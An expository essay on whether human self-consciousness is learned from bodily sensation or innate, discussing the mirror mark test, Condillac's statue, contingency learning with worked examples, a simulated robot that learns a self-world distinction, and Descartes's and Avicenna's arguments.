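# Is human self-consciousness learned from bodily experience or innate?

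## What it would mean for self-consciousness to be learned or innate

Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as oneself. An adult has it when thinking "I am late" or blushing in company, and perhaps, more faintly, all the time. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where it comes from. Some hold that a newborn has sensations and moves its limbs but has no idea that the sensations and movements are its own. The child learns this by discovering that certain bodily sensations go together with what it thinks and intends, while the rest of the world does not. Opponents reply that some self-awareness must be there from the start, either because babies are born with a sense of their own body or because nobody could make such a discovery without already being aware of themselves.

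A baby of two or three months will often hold up a hand and stare at it while the fingers open and close. Unlike a mobile over the cot, which turns whether or not the baby moves, the hand moves at once nearly every time the baby moves its arm, and a feeling in the arm matches what the baby sees. Someone who thinks self-consciousness is learned would say the baby is finding out that the hand belongs to it, while someone who thinks it is innate would say the baby already has a sense of its body and is finding out what one part looks like. Both expect the baby to stare, so the staring can't show which of them is right.

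Several technical terms describe the sensations from which a baby could learn about itself. Proprioception is the sense of the position and movement of one's limbs, which lets a person touch their nose with their eyes shut. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state; *Development of interoception* (2026) includes heartbeat, breathing, hunger, thirst, temperature and pain among the things sensed. Double touch is the paired sensation of touching and being touched. When a baby's hand lands on its cheek, the baby feels the contact in both places, whereas contact with a blanket or a parent's finger produces only one of the two sensations. The psychologist Philippe Rochat (2003), in *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life*, notes that babies bring their hands to their faces very often at birth, and already do so in the last three months of pregnancy.

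Contingency is how much more likely one event is when another occurs than when it does not. For the baby's hand it is a subtraction:

contingency = P(hand moves in view, given a command to the arm) − P(hand moves in view, given no command)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hand moves in view 80 of every 100 times the baby sends its arm a command, and 5 of every 100 times it sends none, perhaps because someone else lifts the arm. The contingency between command and movement is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. If the mobile turns 30 of every 100 times whether or not the baby sends a command, its contingency is zero. Associative learning is a process in which the learner strengthens links between events that reliably occur together. Because contingency is a property of the events and not of the learner, a newborn could in principle live among near-perfect contingencies and learn none of them.

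### A bodily self, a self-concept and awareness of one's thoughts

The words "as oneself" in the definition exclude cases in which people are aware of themselves without realising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) gives the example of a person who looks at an old photograph of themselves without realising who is in it. Small children can recognise themselves only partly. Rochat retells a case from the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, in which a three-year-old with a sticker on her forehead watched herself on a television screen. She said that it was Jennifer, her own name, and that there was a sticker, and then asked, "but why is she wearing my shirt?" She seems not to have fully grasped that the girl on the screen was her.

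Self-consciousness in this general sense takes in at least three capacities, which appear at different ages and may well have different origins.

A bodily self is the implicit sense of one's body as one's own and as distinct from its surroundings. It requires no thought about oneself. Rochat and colleagues found this sense in babies of four to six months who were deciding whether to reach for a toy. Babies who could sit steadily reached for objects at distances where less steady babies did not. When the experimenters put weights on the babies' wrists, which made it harder to balance, the babies reached less, although they could still move their arms easily. They were taking account of their own bodies, which they could have done without thinking "I might fall over".

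A self-concept is a representation of oneself that makes it possible to think about oneself. The developmental psychologist Victoria Southgate (2026), in *How does the developing mind construct a self?*, calls this capacity a developmental achievement that profoundly changes cognition when it emerges. Rochat puts its beginnings at about 18 months, when children also start to distinguish themselves from other people in speech. It continues to develop after that. Three-year-olds who see a sticker on their own head in live video tend to reach up for it, but Povinelli and colleagues found that they do not when the video is a replay from three minutes earlier.

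Awareness of one's own thoughts is the capacity to notice that one is thinking and what one is thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* distinguishes awareness of a thought that occurs in oneself from awareness of oneself as the one having it. Even the first kind develops slowly in children. According to *Self ascriptions* (2015), before the age of seven or eight they often fail to identify thoughts they have had only recently.

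Not everyone would count awareness of one's own body as self-consciousness. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, hunger, pain and proprioception make a person aware of an object, the body, which is in fact that person. A critic can answer that this is like seeing a photograph of oneself without recognizing it, because the person is aware of something that merely happens to be them. The usual reply is that information from proprioception, unlike a photograph, can only be about the person who receives it, so they cannot mistake whose body it is. If that reply is right, self-consciousness comes in degrees, and bodily awareness is a low degree of it.

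In *Psychology: Briefer Course*, the American psychologist William James (1892) drew an older distinction that cuts across these three capacities. He described the whole self as "duplex", partly knower and partly known, and called the knower the I and the known the me. He treated them as two aspects of one person rather than two things, because it is common sense that I and me are identical. The me includes a person's clothes, family, reputation and bank account, as well as the body, which James considered the innermost part of the material me.

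A self-concept is a "me" in James's sense, the self as an object of thought. The bodily self is harder to classify. When a baby reaches for a toy, it is using its body to act, so the body belongs to the "I", but when it stares at its hand, the hand may be starting to become part of a "me". Awareness of one's own thoughts involves both, because the "I" takes its own thinking as an object. Learning can more easily explain the "me", because a child can learn facts about itself much as it learns facts about other things. It is less clear how anyone could learn to be an "I", since there must already be a subject to do the learning. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether this is a real obstacle or only a product of how the problem is worded.

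### The mirror mark test

Most of the evidence about when a self-concept appears comes from the mirror mark test. The experimenter secretly puts a mark on the child's face, where the child can see it only in a mirror, and watches whether the child touches its own face. *Just Before I Recognize Myself* (2018) traces the test to the psychologist Gordon Gallup, who put red marks on the foreheads of chimpanzees in 1970, and to Beulah Amsterdam, who had mothers dab rouge on the side of their babies' noses in 1972.

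*A longitudinal study of the emerging self* (Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues, 2015) used a typical version of the test with two-year-olds in Munich. The child first plays near a large mirror and must look into it at least three times, once for two seconds or more. This familiarises the child with the mirror and shows whether the child touches its face even without a mark. Then, away from the mirror, a parent wipes the child's nose with a cloth that carries hidden traces of lipstick. The experimenter draws the child's eyes back to the mirror, for instance by moving a puppet in front of it, until the child has again looked three times. A child who touches the mark passes.

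Laboratories differ on what else counts as passing. In *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, the experimenters also pointed at the reflection and asked who it was, and they passed children who answered "me" or gave their own name. This rule is laxer because it could pass the girl who wondered about the shirt, who also knew the name.

Western children usually begin to pass the mirror test between 18 and 24 months. In 2010 The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gave the typical Western figures as about half of children at 18 months and 70 per cent by 24 months. Similarly, 68 per cent of the 69 children in the Munich study passed at 24 months (85 per cent of girls and 51 per cent of boys). So it is an overstatement, even for Europe and North America, to say that nearly all children recognise themselves by their second birthday.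 UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* reports that children can recognise themselves earlier if they practise touching their own faces. Outside the West, recognition often comes later. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers* (accepted in 2026), Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months in a farming community in rural Vanuatu. Only 29 per cent passed, the youngest at 24 months, and most children were passing by the end of their third year.

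To pass the mirror test, a child has to connect the face in the mirror with a face that it knows from within. Noticing that the reflection moves when one moves is not enough. From about three months, babies can detect a mismatch between the movement they feel and the movement they see (Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2017, *Cultural differences in self-recognition*), but they keep failing the test for more than a year after that. The test therefore measures the self-concept, James's me. Failing it reveals little about whether a child has a bodily self, and passing it doesn't establish whether the child is aware of itself as a subject with its own view of the world.

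### What "innate" can mean

People who call a trait innate may mean that it is present at birth, that it is not learned, or that it develops reliably whatever a child experiences. Arguments about babies often shift between these meanings, even though a trait can be innate in one sense but not another.

A trait present at birth may still be learned, because learning starts in the womb. Newborns prefer their mother's voice to a stranger's because they have heard it for weeks before birth. They could have learned about their own bodies in a similar way, since fetuses often touch their own faces. Newborns also respond differently to their own touch and to someone else's. Rochat calls this capacity to tell self from world "innate", but then traces it to perceptual experiences that only one's own body provides, some of them from before birth. The capacity would then be innate in the sense of being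 present at birth, but it might still be learned.

Conversely, an ability that appears late in development is not necessarily learned. Puberty arrives a decade or so after birth, and nobody learns it. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* (2021), a study of finches and crows, cites the view that mirror recognition is not innate because children develop it only between the ages of two and three. But mirror recognition might also have to wait for some part of the brain to mature. Its late appearance shows only that children have had time to learn it.

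A trait can develop in nearly everyone and still be learned. Nearly all children come to expect dropped objects to fall, and they very likely learn this, since they all grow up seeing objects fall. Similarly, every healthy baby has a body that moves when the baby tries to move it, so a sense of a bodily self could be both universal and learned. An unlearned trait can also depend on circumstances. Puberty isn't learned, for example, but badly nourished children reach it later.

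It also matters which experiences a study varies. Ross and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Priel and de Schonen in which Bedouin infants who had never used mirrors passed the mark test at the same age as Israeli infants who had. This is good evidence that children do not need practice with mirrors, but not that they could do without bodily experience or company, since both groups had spent their whole lives moving about, touching themselves and being looked after. To test that, researchers would have to find children who grew up without the usual sensations or attention, because it would be unethical to deprive children of either.

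Even people who think self-consciousness is learned must accept that some abilities are innate. A baby that learns by association must already be able to form associations and have sensations to associate. The disagreement is over whether babies also start with any awareness of self.

### Four views

According to the learned-correlation view, a child develops self-consciousness by learning which sensations go with its own commands and thoughts. The view is primarily an account of the bodily self, but its defenders hope to extend it to the self-concept and to awareness of one's own thoughts.

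The precondition view holds that people must have some self-awareness before they can learn anything about themselves. Its best-known source is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", and it mainly concerns awareness of one's own thoughts and of the self that has them.

According to the innate-body view, babies are born with a bodily self, and later self-consciousness builds on it. The view is mainly about the bodily self and is compatible with a good deal of learning after birth.

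On the social view, people acquire self-consciousness by being attended to, mirrored or addressed by others. The view is mainly about the self-concept, but some supporters also apply it to more basic and more sophisticated forms of self-consciousness. *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* (2024) argues that infants acquire even bodily self-awareness through a caregiver, and the Centre for Early Childhood's *Know ourselves* applies the view to children's discovery that they are thinkers.

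The four views are about different capacities, so some of them are compatible. A baby might be born with a bodily self and acquire a self-concept two years later through people talking to it. The learned-correlation view and the innate-body view conflict over the bodily self only if "innate" means unlearned. If it only means present at birth, both could be true, with the learning taking place in the womb.

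## The view that the self is learned from correlations between command and sensation

The French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac, in his *Traité des sensations* (Treatise on the Sensations, 1754), imagined a statue that acquires the human senses one at a time. The statue has a mind but starts with no ideas or memories. If it can only smell, and someone holds a rose to its nose, it experiences itself as the smell and does not think that there is a rose nearby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac*, a statue that could only see would likewise experience itself as being each of the colours before it. It would have sensations but would not distinguish itself from other things. On the learned-correlation view, human life begins in much the same condition.

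Condillac's statue learns to distinguish its body from other things by touch. When its hand lands on its chest, it feels solidity in both the hand and the chest (double touch), so it experiences itself as two solid parts, one outside the other. If the statue lifts its hand and puts it down on its knee, it finds another part of itself but has no idea how the knee is connected to the chest. If it slides the hand down without lifting it, it feels an unbroken series of paired sensations, the same each time it repeats the movement. Condillac thinks this is enough for it to conclude that it has one continuous body. When the hand touches a stone, the statue feels solidity only in the hand, and it judges that there is something solid which is not itself.

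At first the statue moves about with no aim and enjoys the movement. When its hand happens on something pleasantly warm or cool, the statue stops to feel it. When the sensation fades, the statue remembers that moving was pleasant and starts to move again. After many such episodes, it recalls that its pleasures came from its movements, and it feels that it can move at will. From then on it moves in order to find things.

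Condillac also thought the statue needed contrasts. If it had only ever held globes of one size, it would never form the idea of a globe, because it would have no reason to attend to the shape its hand always took. He was writing about shapes, but the same reasoning applies to the body. A creature that had only ever touched itself would have no reason to notice that some touches come in pairs and others do not.

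Condillac says little about how repeated sensations lead the statue to a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts his treatment of association among his great shortcomings, since he did little more than use the word. Modern defenders of the view have tried to supply the missing explanation.

### Which regularity does the learner use?

One possible cue to the self is what stays constant in experience. In *Speculations on the emergence of self-awareness in big-brained organisms* (2007), Emmanuel Tannenbaum argued that self-awareness is a learned behaviour that appears in any animal whose brain is good enough at association and memory. A brain receives information from the vantage point of one body. Rooms and people come and go, but the hands, the tip of the nose and the feeling of the limbs are part of almost every scene. As the brain combines more senses, the changing parts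 average out like noise and the constant part stands out more strongly. The result is what Tannenbaum calls a self-image, a set of associations that need not be a picture. Constancy cannot be the only cue, though, because a baby that spends its first weeks in one cot may see the bars about as often as its own hands.

In *The development of body representations* (2021), Carina de Klerk, Maria Laura Filippetti and Silvia Rigato emphasize agreement between the senses. When a baby watches its own hand touch a toy, the neurons that respond to the sight, touch and position of the hand are active together. This strengthens the connections between them, so that later a touch on the hand is enough to activate the neurons for sight and position too. In the womb, the baby can mainly combine touch with proprioception, and after birth it can combine both with sight.

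Some of the best evidence that such associations matter comes from adults. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter hides a person's hand and strokes it in time with a rubber hand that the person can see. The person starts to feel that the rubber hand is part of their body, and that their real hand is closer to the rubber one than it is. The illusion weakens if the strokes are out of time or the rubber hand lies in an unnatural position. Children aged six to eight accept a rubber hand much larger than their own as readily as one of the right size. De Klerk and colleagues think this is because children have had less time to form firm expectations about their hands.

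Adults are also worse at telling which of their hands someone has touched when their hands are crossed, presumably because they are used to feeling the left hand on the left. Practice with crossed hands reduces the error. Crossing the hands behind the back, where people rarely see them, causes less difficulty, as one would expect if the difficulty came from associations between sight and touch. But as de Klerk and colleagues point out, experience could change an adult's sense of the body without having created it in infancy.

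Mateusz Woźniak (2024), in *How to grow a self*, gives the main role to the baby's own commands. On this account, whatever the baby's movements reliably bring about is self, and the rest is world. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar line of research, according to which infants work out what is probably part of their body by separating what they control systematically from what they control only partly. This version best fits the name "learned-correlation view".

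### How a brain could sort sensations into mine and not mine

Woźniak starts with an idealised fetus that can feel touch and the position of its limbs but has no idea that anything causes these feelings. Its experience is like white noise coming through several senses at once.

The fetus also moves, more or less at random. When its motor system sends a command to the hand, a particular pattern of touch and limb position follows, and a command to the leg produces a different pattern. These pairings recur almost every time, whereas the jolts from the mother's walking arrive whatever the fetus does. The brain can therefore divide its sensations into those that its commands predict and those that they don't. Woźniak compares this to cluster analysis, a family of statistical methods that sort items into groups that haven't been defined in advance. The two groups of sensations are the first crude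 models of self and environment, though the fetus doesn't need to understand what they mean.

The two groups differ in contingency, which psychologists write as ΔP and calculate with the same subtraction used for the baby's hand and the mobile over the cot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fetus feels its hand move after 95 of every 100 commands to the hand, and in 5 of every 100 moments without a command, because something has pushed the hand. Suppose also that it feels itself sway with its mother's movement in 20 of every 100 moments, whether or not it has sent a command.

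- Own hand: ΔP = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90
- Mother's movement: ΔP = 0.20 − 0.20 = 0

The two values are so far apart that even a very rough sorting would get them right.

A fetus obviously does not keep a tally and work out percentages. It needs a rule by which each new event slightly changes what it expects. The best-known rule of this kind is the one that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals. The learned-correlation view does not depend on this particular rule, which serves here to show how little machinery the learning requires. In its simplest form it is:

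new strength = old strength + α × (outcome − old strength)

The strength is that of the link between command and sensation. The outcome is 1 if the sensation occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3 and no link at the start, three commands that each produce the sensation have these effects:

1. 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30
2. 0.30 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.51
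3. 0.51 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.657

Each step is smaller than the last because the sensation is less of a surprise. If something blocks the hand on the fourth attempt, the strength falls to 0.657 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.657), or about 0.46.

This simple form tracks only how often a sensation follows a command, so it would eventually give the swaying a strength of about 0.20, although the commands don't affect it. The full rule corrects this by comparing the outcome with the combined prediction of everything present, including the background, which is always there. When the fetus is not sending commands, the background comes to predict swaying with a strength of 0.20. When a command does occur, the background already accounts for the swaying, so the command gains no strength. For the feeling of the moving hand, the background accounts for 0.05 and the command for 0.90. In the long run the command's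 strength therefore settles close to ΔP, provided the learner learns as fast when a sensation is absent as when it occurs.

### Blinking, and where the idea of "me" comes from

Sorting sensations is different from thinking that one causes some of them. Woźniak borrows an example from the philosophers Jakob Hohwy and John Michael, in which everything a person sees goes dark for an instant every few seconds. The darkness coincides perfectly with commands to the eyelids, which suggests that the person is causing it by blinking rather than that the light keeps going off.

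In the Bayesian theory of the brain that Woźniak adopts, the brain weighs such explanations by how well each predicts its sensations and how plausible each was beforehand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that darkness follows a given eyelid command with probability 0.99 if blinking causes it and 0.10 if the lamp is faulty. If darkness follows three such commands in a row, the evidence favours blinking by (0.99 / 0.10)³, or about 970 to 1. If the brain initially considered blinking a hundred times less likely than a faulty lamp, it would now consider blinking almost ten times more likely.

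However, a brain can only weigh explanations it has. If "I am doing this" is not among them, its starting probability is in effect zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it, because zero times 970 is still zero. Woźniak accepts that an organism needs at least a rudimentary model of itself as something that causes sensations to realise that it is the cause. Followers of Descartes will suspect that this is circular, since learning about the self would then require already having a model of it.

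Woźniak responds to the charge of circularity by proposing that the brain can form new explanations by recombining those it already has. The proposal is modeled on the psychologist Susan Carey's account of how children learn about numbers. Children first grasp "one", some months later "two", then "three", as if these were separate facts. At some point they connect these words with their sense of larger and smaller amounts, and they understand what a number is. In the same way, the fetus would first sort its sensations into two groups and then treat each group as having a cause. This is a reasonable sketch, but Woźniak does not specify a general mechanism by which the brain recombines its models, and whether the account is circular depends on that step.

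### From the felt body to the word "I"

According to Woźniak, the baby applies the same rule to sight and hearing after birth. The hands it sees moving and the crying it hears both correlate with its commands, so they become part of the self. Woźniak thinks this may happen very early, because a baby practises with its hands almost all the time it is awake.

Recognising oneself in a mirror is harder. By the end of the first year, a baby has a model of its own body as seen from within and a model of other people as seen from outside. Neither model fits the reflection, which looks like another baby but copies everything the baby does. Many babies ignore the reflection for a while. It makes sense only when the baby combines the two models and understands that the reflection shows how it looks to other people. Woźniak regards this as a flash of insight that relies on general intelligence and not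 on a special faculty for recognising oneself.

Some neurological cases suggest that the brain keeps the two views of the body separate. Woźniak cites a 52-year-old man with a degenerative brain disease who could not point to any part of his own body, though he could point to every part of the examiner's. He could name a part of his own body when someone touched it, and could point correctly when he looked in a mirror. He seems to have lost the view of his body from within but kept the view from outside. Such cases are very rare, and Woźniak calls them only preliminary evidence.

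Correlations between motor commands and sensations cannot explain the parts of the self-concept that develop after a child recognises itself in a mirror. A child comes to think of itself as brave or Polish, for example, but its nationality does not vary with its movements. Woźniak therefore supposes that humans are born with early forms of two further distinctions. One is between what is mine and what is not, which even territorial animals seem to make. The other is between people close to me and strangers, which newborns already make when they tell their mother from other women. On this account, the child then notices that it can sort anything into self and not-self, and extends the habit to character traits, memories and beliefs. If possession comes first, children should understand and say "mine" before they say "I". One study that Woźniak cites found that toddlers' use of such words tended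 to correlate with their understanding of possession, but that neither was related to recognising themselves in a mirror. This is a difficulty for the view that a single learning process produces the whole self-concept.

Tannenbaum tries to explain more by association alone. In Tannenbaum's example, a hungry creature called Sam says "Give Sam food". The food goes to Sam's hands and mouth, which are already part of Sam's self-image, so the name becomes part of it too. Remembering everyone's name is a nuisance in a large group, so "me" serves as a temporary label for whoever is speaking. A child can learn this by noticing that many different people call themselves "me", and that someone who is "me" at one moment is "you" at the next. The child must also know that the one who is hungry is the one who is talking, and Tannenbaum argues that association can link the two because the same mouth eats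 and talks.

This is a plausible account of how a child could learn to use the word correctly, but it is less clear that it explains self-consciousness. The three-year-old who asked why the girl on the screen was wearing her shirt also used the right name for that girl. A critic can say that Tannenbaum's creature tracks one body very well without ever realising that the body is its own.

### Why it is not enough that something obeys

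By itself, the rule "what obeys my commands is me" includes too much and also leaves out parts of the body. A baby's reflection obeys perfectly, and a mobile obeys almost as well when psychologists tie it to the baby's ankle with a ribbon, as they often do in experiments on learning, but neither is part of the baby. The rule also excludes the baby's heart, which beats without any command, and its arm when a parent lifts it.

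Tannenbaum saw the problem with reflections and proposed two further cues. First, a person feels their real arm in the place where they see it. Second, whenever they use the arm, they see it from a particular angle, with the shoulder close to the eyes and the hand further away. The reflected arm appears somewhere else and faces the other way. Double touch, the cue that Condillac's statue used, is a third, because a baby that pats the knee in the mirror feels only glass.

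| | Moves on the baby's command | Felt where the baby sees it | Gives double touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby's own hand | yes | yes | yes |
| Baby's own hand when a parent lifts it | no | yes | yes |
| Reflection of the hand | yes | no | no |
| Mobile tied to the baby's ankle | mostly | no | no |
| Parent's hand | no | no | no |

Touch and position sort these cases better than commands do. But to notice that it feels its hand where it sees it, a baby must already be able to tell where on its body a feeling comes from. Tannenbaum leaves open whether this ability is learned or innate. It cannot require much self-awareness, since a dog can scratch an itch with its eyes closed.

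The heart is a harder case for Woźniak, who thinks internal sensations change too slowly, and with too little pattern, to teach a fetus the difference between self and world. Woźniak suggests that once the fetus has learned this difference by moving, its brain classes these sensations as internal and adds them to the self. That may be right, but the fetus commands neither its heartbeat nor its mother's footsteps, so the account needs some other reason for the brain to class only the heartbeat as internal.

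### A simulated robot in a cot

Researchers can test whether correlation can separate a body from its surroundings by building a system that has little other information. *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* (Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot that lay on its back, like a baby in a cot, under a rotating ring of coloured boxes that served as a mobile. The robot moved its hands towards randomly chosen points. A camera in its head recorded its view, and sensors recorded the positions and speeds of its 23 joints as a stand-in for proprioception.

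The researchers fed the images and joint readings to a neural network with two pathways. The self pathway had to compress both into one short code and then reconstruct both from it. The world pathway received only the images and had to reconstruct only those. A mask set how much each pathway contributed to each pixel of the final image. Joint angles indicate where the arms are but not where the boxes are, so having to reconstruct them pushed the self pathway towards encoding the body. The network received no labels showing which pixels belonged to the robot. The researchers used the simulator's record of those pixels only to evaluate the results.

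They trained the self pathway alone for the first 10,000 rounds, then both pathways together until round 100,000. In the first stage the network found only the rough outline of the body. Accuracy jumped once the world pathway was added, and the network learned to divide the picture between the robot's body and the mobile. It could find the body about as well from joint readings alone as from joint readings and images together, and slightly less well from images alone. Its main mistake was to assign part of the torso to the world pathway. The torso hardly moved, so there was less correlation to identify it by.

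When the researchers removed the joint readings, the network no longer separated body from world properly. This is the most important result for the learned-correlation view, because the network still had moving images to learn from but no joint readings to match them with.

A second layer then took the first layer's code for the body, together with the hand movements that the robot was about to make, and learned to predict how the body would feel and look. Even 100 steps ahead, it predicted close to 90 per cent of the pixels correctly. Manneschi and colleagues also tested whether it helped to learn the correlations first and the predictions afterwards. When they trained both layers together from the start, the network predicted the joints about as well but was worse at finding the body from images alone. When they let prediction errors reshape the whole network, the results were better than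 with the staged method, but the staged method needed about 98 per cent fewer calculations. That trade-off could suit a growing brain, which uses a great deal of energy.

The simulation shows that correlation can be enough to pick out a body in a visual scene. It supports de Klerk and colleagues more directly than Woźniak, because the first layer matches joint readings with images and never receives the commands. The simulation also relies on the assumption that joint readings belong to the self. Manneschi and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their system extends the self to visual input if one already counts proprioception as part of the self.

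The designers also chose to give the network two pathways. The network learned what to put in each, but it did not discover that there were two kinds of thing to sort. When the researchers left out the stage in which the self pathway trained alone, the world pathway took over almost the entire picture and the visual division largely disappeared. A baby's brain would need some equivalent of the two pathways and the early training stage, and if evolution provides it, then part of the distinction between self and world is innate. Manneschi and colleagues suggest that one possible equivalent is newborns' poor vision beyond about 30 centimetres, which may keep their attention on their own hands.

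The experiment provides no evidence about whether the robot experiences anything. The robot also has no self-concept, and its designers leave reflective self-awareness to future models.

### What the view predicts

If babies learn about themselves from correlated sensations, extra practice should speed up that learning. De Klerk and colleagues predict that babies who train to reach across the middle of their body will become better at locating a touch when their arms are crossed. They also expect extra time in front of mirrors to help babies recognize themselves sooner, as training has done for monkeys. When they wrote, nobody had yet settled the matter by varying infants' experience and following them over time. Without such studies, researchers can't rule out that babies get better at both reaching and locating touch because their brains mature.

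Deprivation should have the opposite effect. Condillac already argued that if every movement had caused the statue sharp pain from the first moment, it would have stayed still and never learned that anything existed outside it. Tannenbaum suggests, purely as a thought experiment, that cutting off sensation early in life could prevent a self-image from forming. He adds that the brain receives so many signals from inside the body that only a drastic reduction would work. This makes the prediction hard to test, since a child who lacks one sense still has many others to correlate.

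Woźniak's version is more specific about which kinds of deprivation should affect the self. Someone blind from birth would probably have no visual model of their own body but could have the other self-models. Children who grew up among people but were rarely touched, as in Romanian orphanages under Ceaușescu, should still develop every kind of self-model, although perhaps late or in an altered form. A child with no human company would have a bodily self but no abstract one. Woźniak therefore disagrees with those who believe that even the bodily self depends on a caregiver's touch.

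The view also implies that babies should learn first about the parts of the body that give them the most correlated sensation, and they do locate a buzzing on the mouth or hand at a younger age than one on the ear or forehead. They should also become more precise about which limb has which effect. In studies that Jacquey and colleagues review, two-month-olds with one arm tied to a mobile moved all four limbs more, three-month-olds moved both arms, and four-month-olds moved only the arm with the ribbon. The reviewers concede that it is hard to show directly that learning causes this change.

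Tannenbaum and Woźniak make different predictions about how the self-concept develops. Tannenbaum suggests that a self-image may form suddenly once the brain has accumulated enough associations, as water freezes at a certain temperature. In that case, children should start to recognise themselves in the mirror almost overnight. Woźniak expects a series of separate steps, so brain damage could destroy an early model and spare a later one.

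These theories explain less than the phrase "learning to be self-conscious" suggests. De Klerk and colleagues set out to explain only body representation, which they define as the ability to combine sight, touch and proprioception into a coherent representation of one's body. Woźniak writes about self-representation, the information a brain holds about its owner, much of which is unconscious. Woźniak assumes that every conscious experience of oneself depends on some such representation, but does not try to explain what makes a representation conscious. Tannenbaum defines self-awareness by the behaviour that goes with it and dismisses the question of what it is as meaningless.

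Woźniak concedes that although a fetus could learn to tell self from world in the way described, the distinction is "almost certainly innate in humans", because it is so useful for survival that evolution probably built it in. One piece of evidence is that some people born without a limb still feel a phantom one, though researchers disagree about how to explain this. Woźniak admits that the more self-models turn out to be innate, the less the theory explains. On this account, children almost certainly still have to learn to recognise themselves in mirrors and to think about themselves in the abstract.

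## The objection from Descartes: awareness of oneself must come first

People who think that a child must be aware of itself before it can learn about itself usually appeal to Descartes, although he never argued for quite this view. He was looking for something he could not doubt, and found that he could not doubt his own existence.

### What Descartes could not doubt

In the second part of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), the French philosopher René Descartes supposes that everything he sees is false, that his memory misleads him, and that he has no senses or body. He also supposes that shape, movement and place are fictions of his mind, and imagines a supremely powerful and cunning being that constantly tries to deceive him. He must still exist, though, because nobody can deceive someone who does not exist. He concludes that "I am, I exist" is "necessarily true each time it is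 expressed by me". Philosophers call this argument the cogito, after the Latin *cogito, ergo sum* ("I think, therefore I am"), a sentence from his other books.

Descartes then asks what he is. He used to think he had a face, hands and arms, but he is now supposing that there are no bodies. Eating, walking and sensing also need a body, and in dreams he has often seemed to sense things that were not there. Only thinking is left, and he cannot doubt that he thinks, because doubting is a kind of thinking. He therefore calls himself a thinking thing. He uses "thinking" broadly, for willing, imagining and even seeming to see, since he is certain that he seems to see a light even if there is none.

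Descartes did not think he had yet proved that the mind is distinct from the body. He admits in the same meditation that the bodily things he is supposing not to exist may, for all he knows, be the same as himself. In a December 1640 letter to his friend Marin Mersenne, included in his *Correspondence*, he explains that the Second Meditation only shows how to conceive the soul without the body, and that the proof of the distinction comes in the Sixth. He was right to be careful, because a person can be certain that there is water in a glass and doubt that there is any hydrogen in it, even though water contains hydrogen.

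Descartes nevertheless cared mainly about the distinction. When a correspondent told him that Augustine had argued from thinking to existing more than a thousand years earlier, Descartes replied that the inference was so simple that anyone could have made it. He wrote that he himself used it to show that the thinking "I" is an immaterial substance.

Whether Descartes was right that the mind is immaterial does not settle how self-consciousness originates. An immaterial mind might still need bodily sensations to find out that it exists, and a wholly physical animal might be aware of itself from birth.

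### What he thought about infants

In a letter of August 1641 to an anonymous critic who called himself Hyperaspistes, Descartes maintained that the soul is always thinking, even in an unborn child. He reached this view by reasoning, not by watching babies. He believed that thinking is the essence of the soul, as taking up space is the essence of a body, and that nothing can exist without its essence.

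Descartes conjectured that a mind newly joined to an infant's body spends all its time on confused feelings of pain, pleasure, heat and cold. Adults have some freedom to think about other things, but less when they are ill or asleep, and he thought that the youngest children have the least. Yet he also wrote that the infant already has the ideas of God, of itself and of all self-evident truths, in the way that adults have them when they are thinking about something else. In his view, the infant does not acquire these ideas as it grows up, and if its soul could leave "the prison of the body", it would find them within itself.

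This is almost the reverse of Condillac's account, in which a statue learns from touch that it has a body and that other things exist. Descartes's infant already has an idea of itself, but sensation keeps it from noticing. In another letter, Descartes complained that the judgements of early childhood accustom people to credit the body with things that belong to the soul, and vice versa.

It is less clear what it means for an infant to have an idea that it never thinks about. In the same letter to Hyperaspistes, Descartes describes an implicit idea of God as a disposition to think of God consciously, and remarks that some people might not notice the idea even after reading his *Meditations* a thousand times. If the idea of oneself is innate only in this sense, defenders of the learned-correlation view can agree that humans are born disposed to think about themselves eventually. The two sides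 would still disagree about whether experience supplies the idea or merely stops preventing people from noticing it. But it is hard to see how watching newborns could settle this, because a dormant idea of itself would make no difference to how a baby behaves.

Elsewhere Descartes described something more active, an inner awareness that is innate in everyone and always comes before reflection. His critics had objected that to be certain you are thinking, you must know that you know it, and know that you know that, and so on for ever. In *Objections VI and Replies*, he answered that no such reflection is necessary, because people know through this inner awareness that they think and exist. The theologian Antoine Arnauld, commenting on the *Meditations*, had found it far from obvious that people are conscious of everything in themselves and, as Boris Hennig recounts, had given the example of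 a child in the womb.

Lähteenmäki (2007), in *Orders of Consciousness and Forms of Reflexivity in Descartes*, tries to make these remarks consistent by distinguishing three types of consciousness. In the most rudimentary type, an experience is present to someone. In the second, the person also perceives the experience as something in particular, as when an adult feels something and notices at the same moment that it is new. The third and most demanding type is deliberate reflection on one's own thoughts. Infants have only the rudimentary type. When a newborn is cold, the cold is present to it, but it does not recognise the feeling as a feeling or as the same one it had yesterday. Whether such a newborn is self-conscious depends on whether rudimentary consciousness is enough for self-consciousness.

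### A man with no sensations

In the eleventh century the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence floating in a void, with none of his senses working. Avicenna held that this flying man would still be aware of himself, and concluded that the self the man is aware of cannot be a body known through the senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Jain writer Prabhācandra gave a very similar argument in the same century, while several thinkers of India's Advaita Vedānta school argued that there is no self-awareness without a body.

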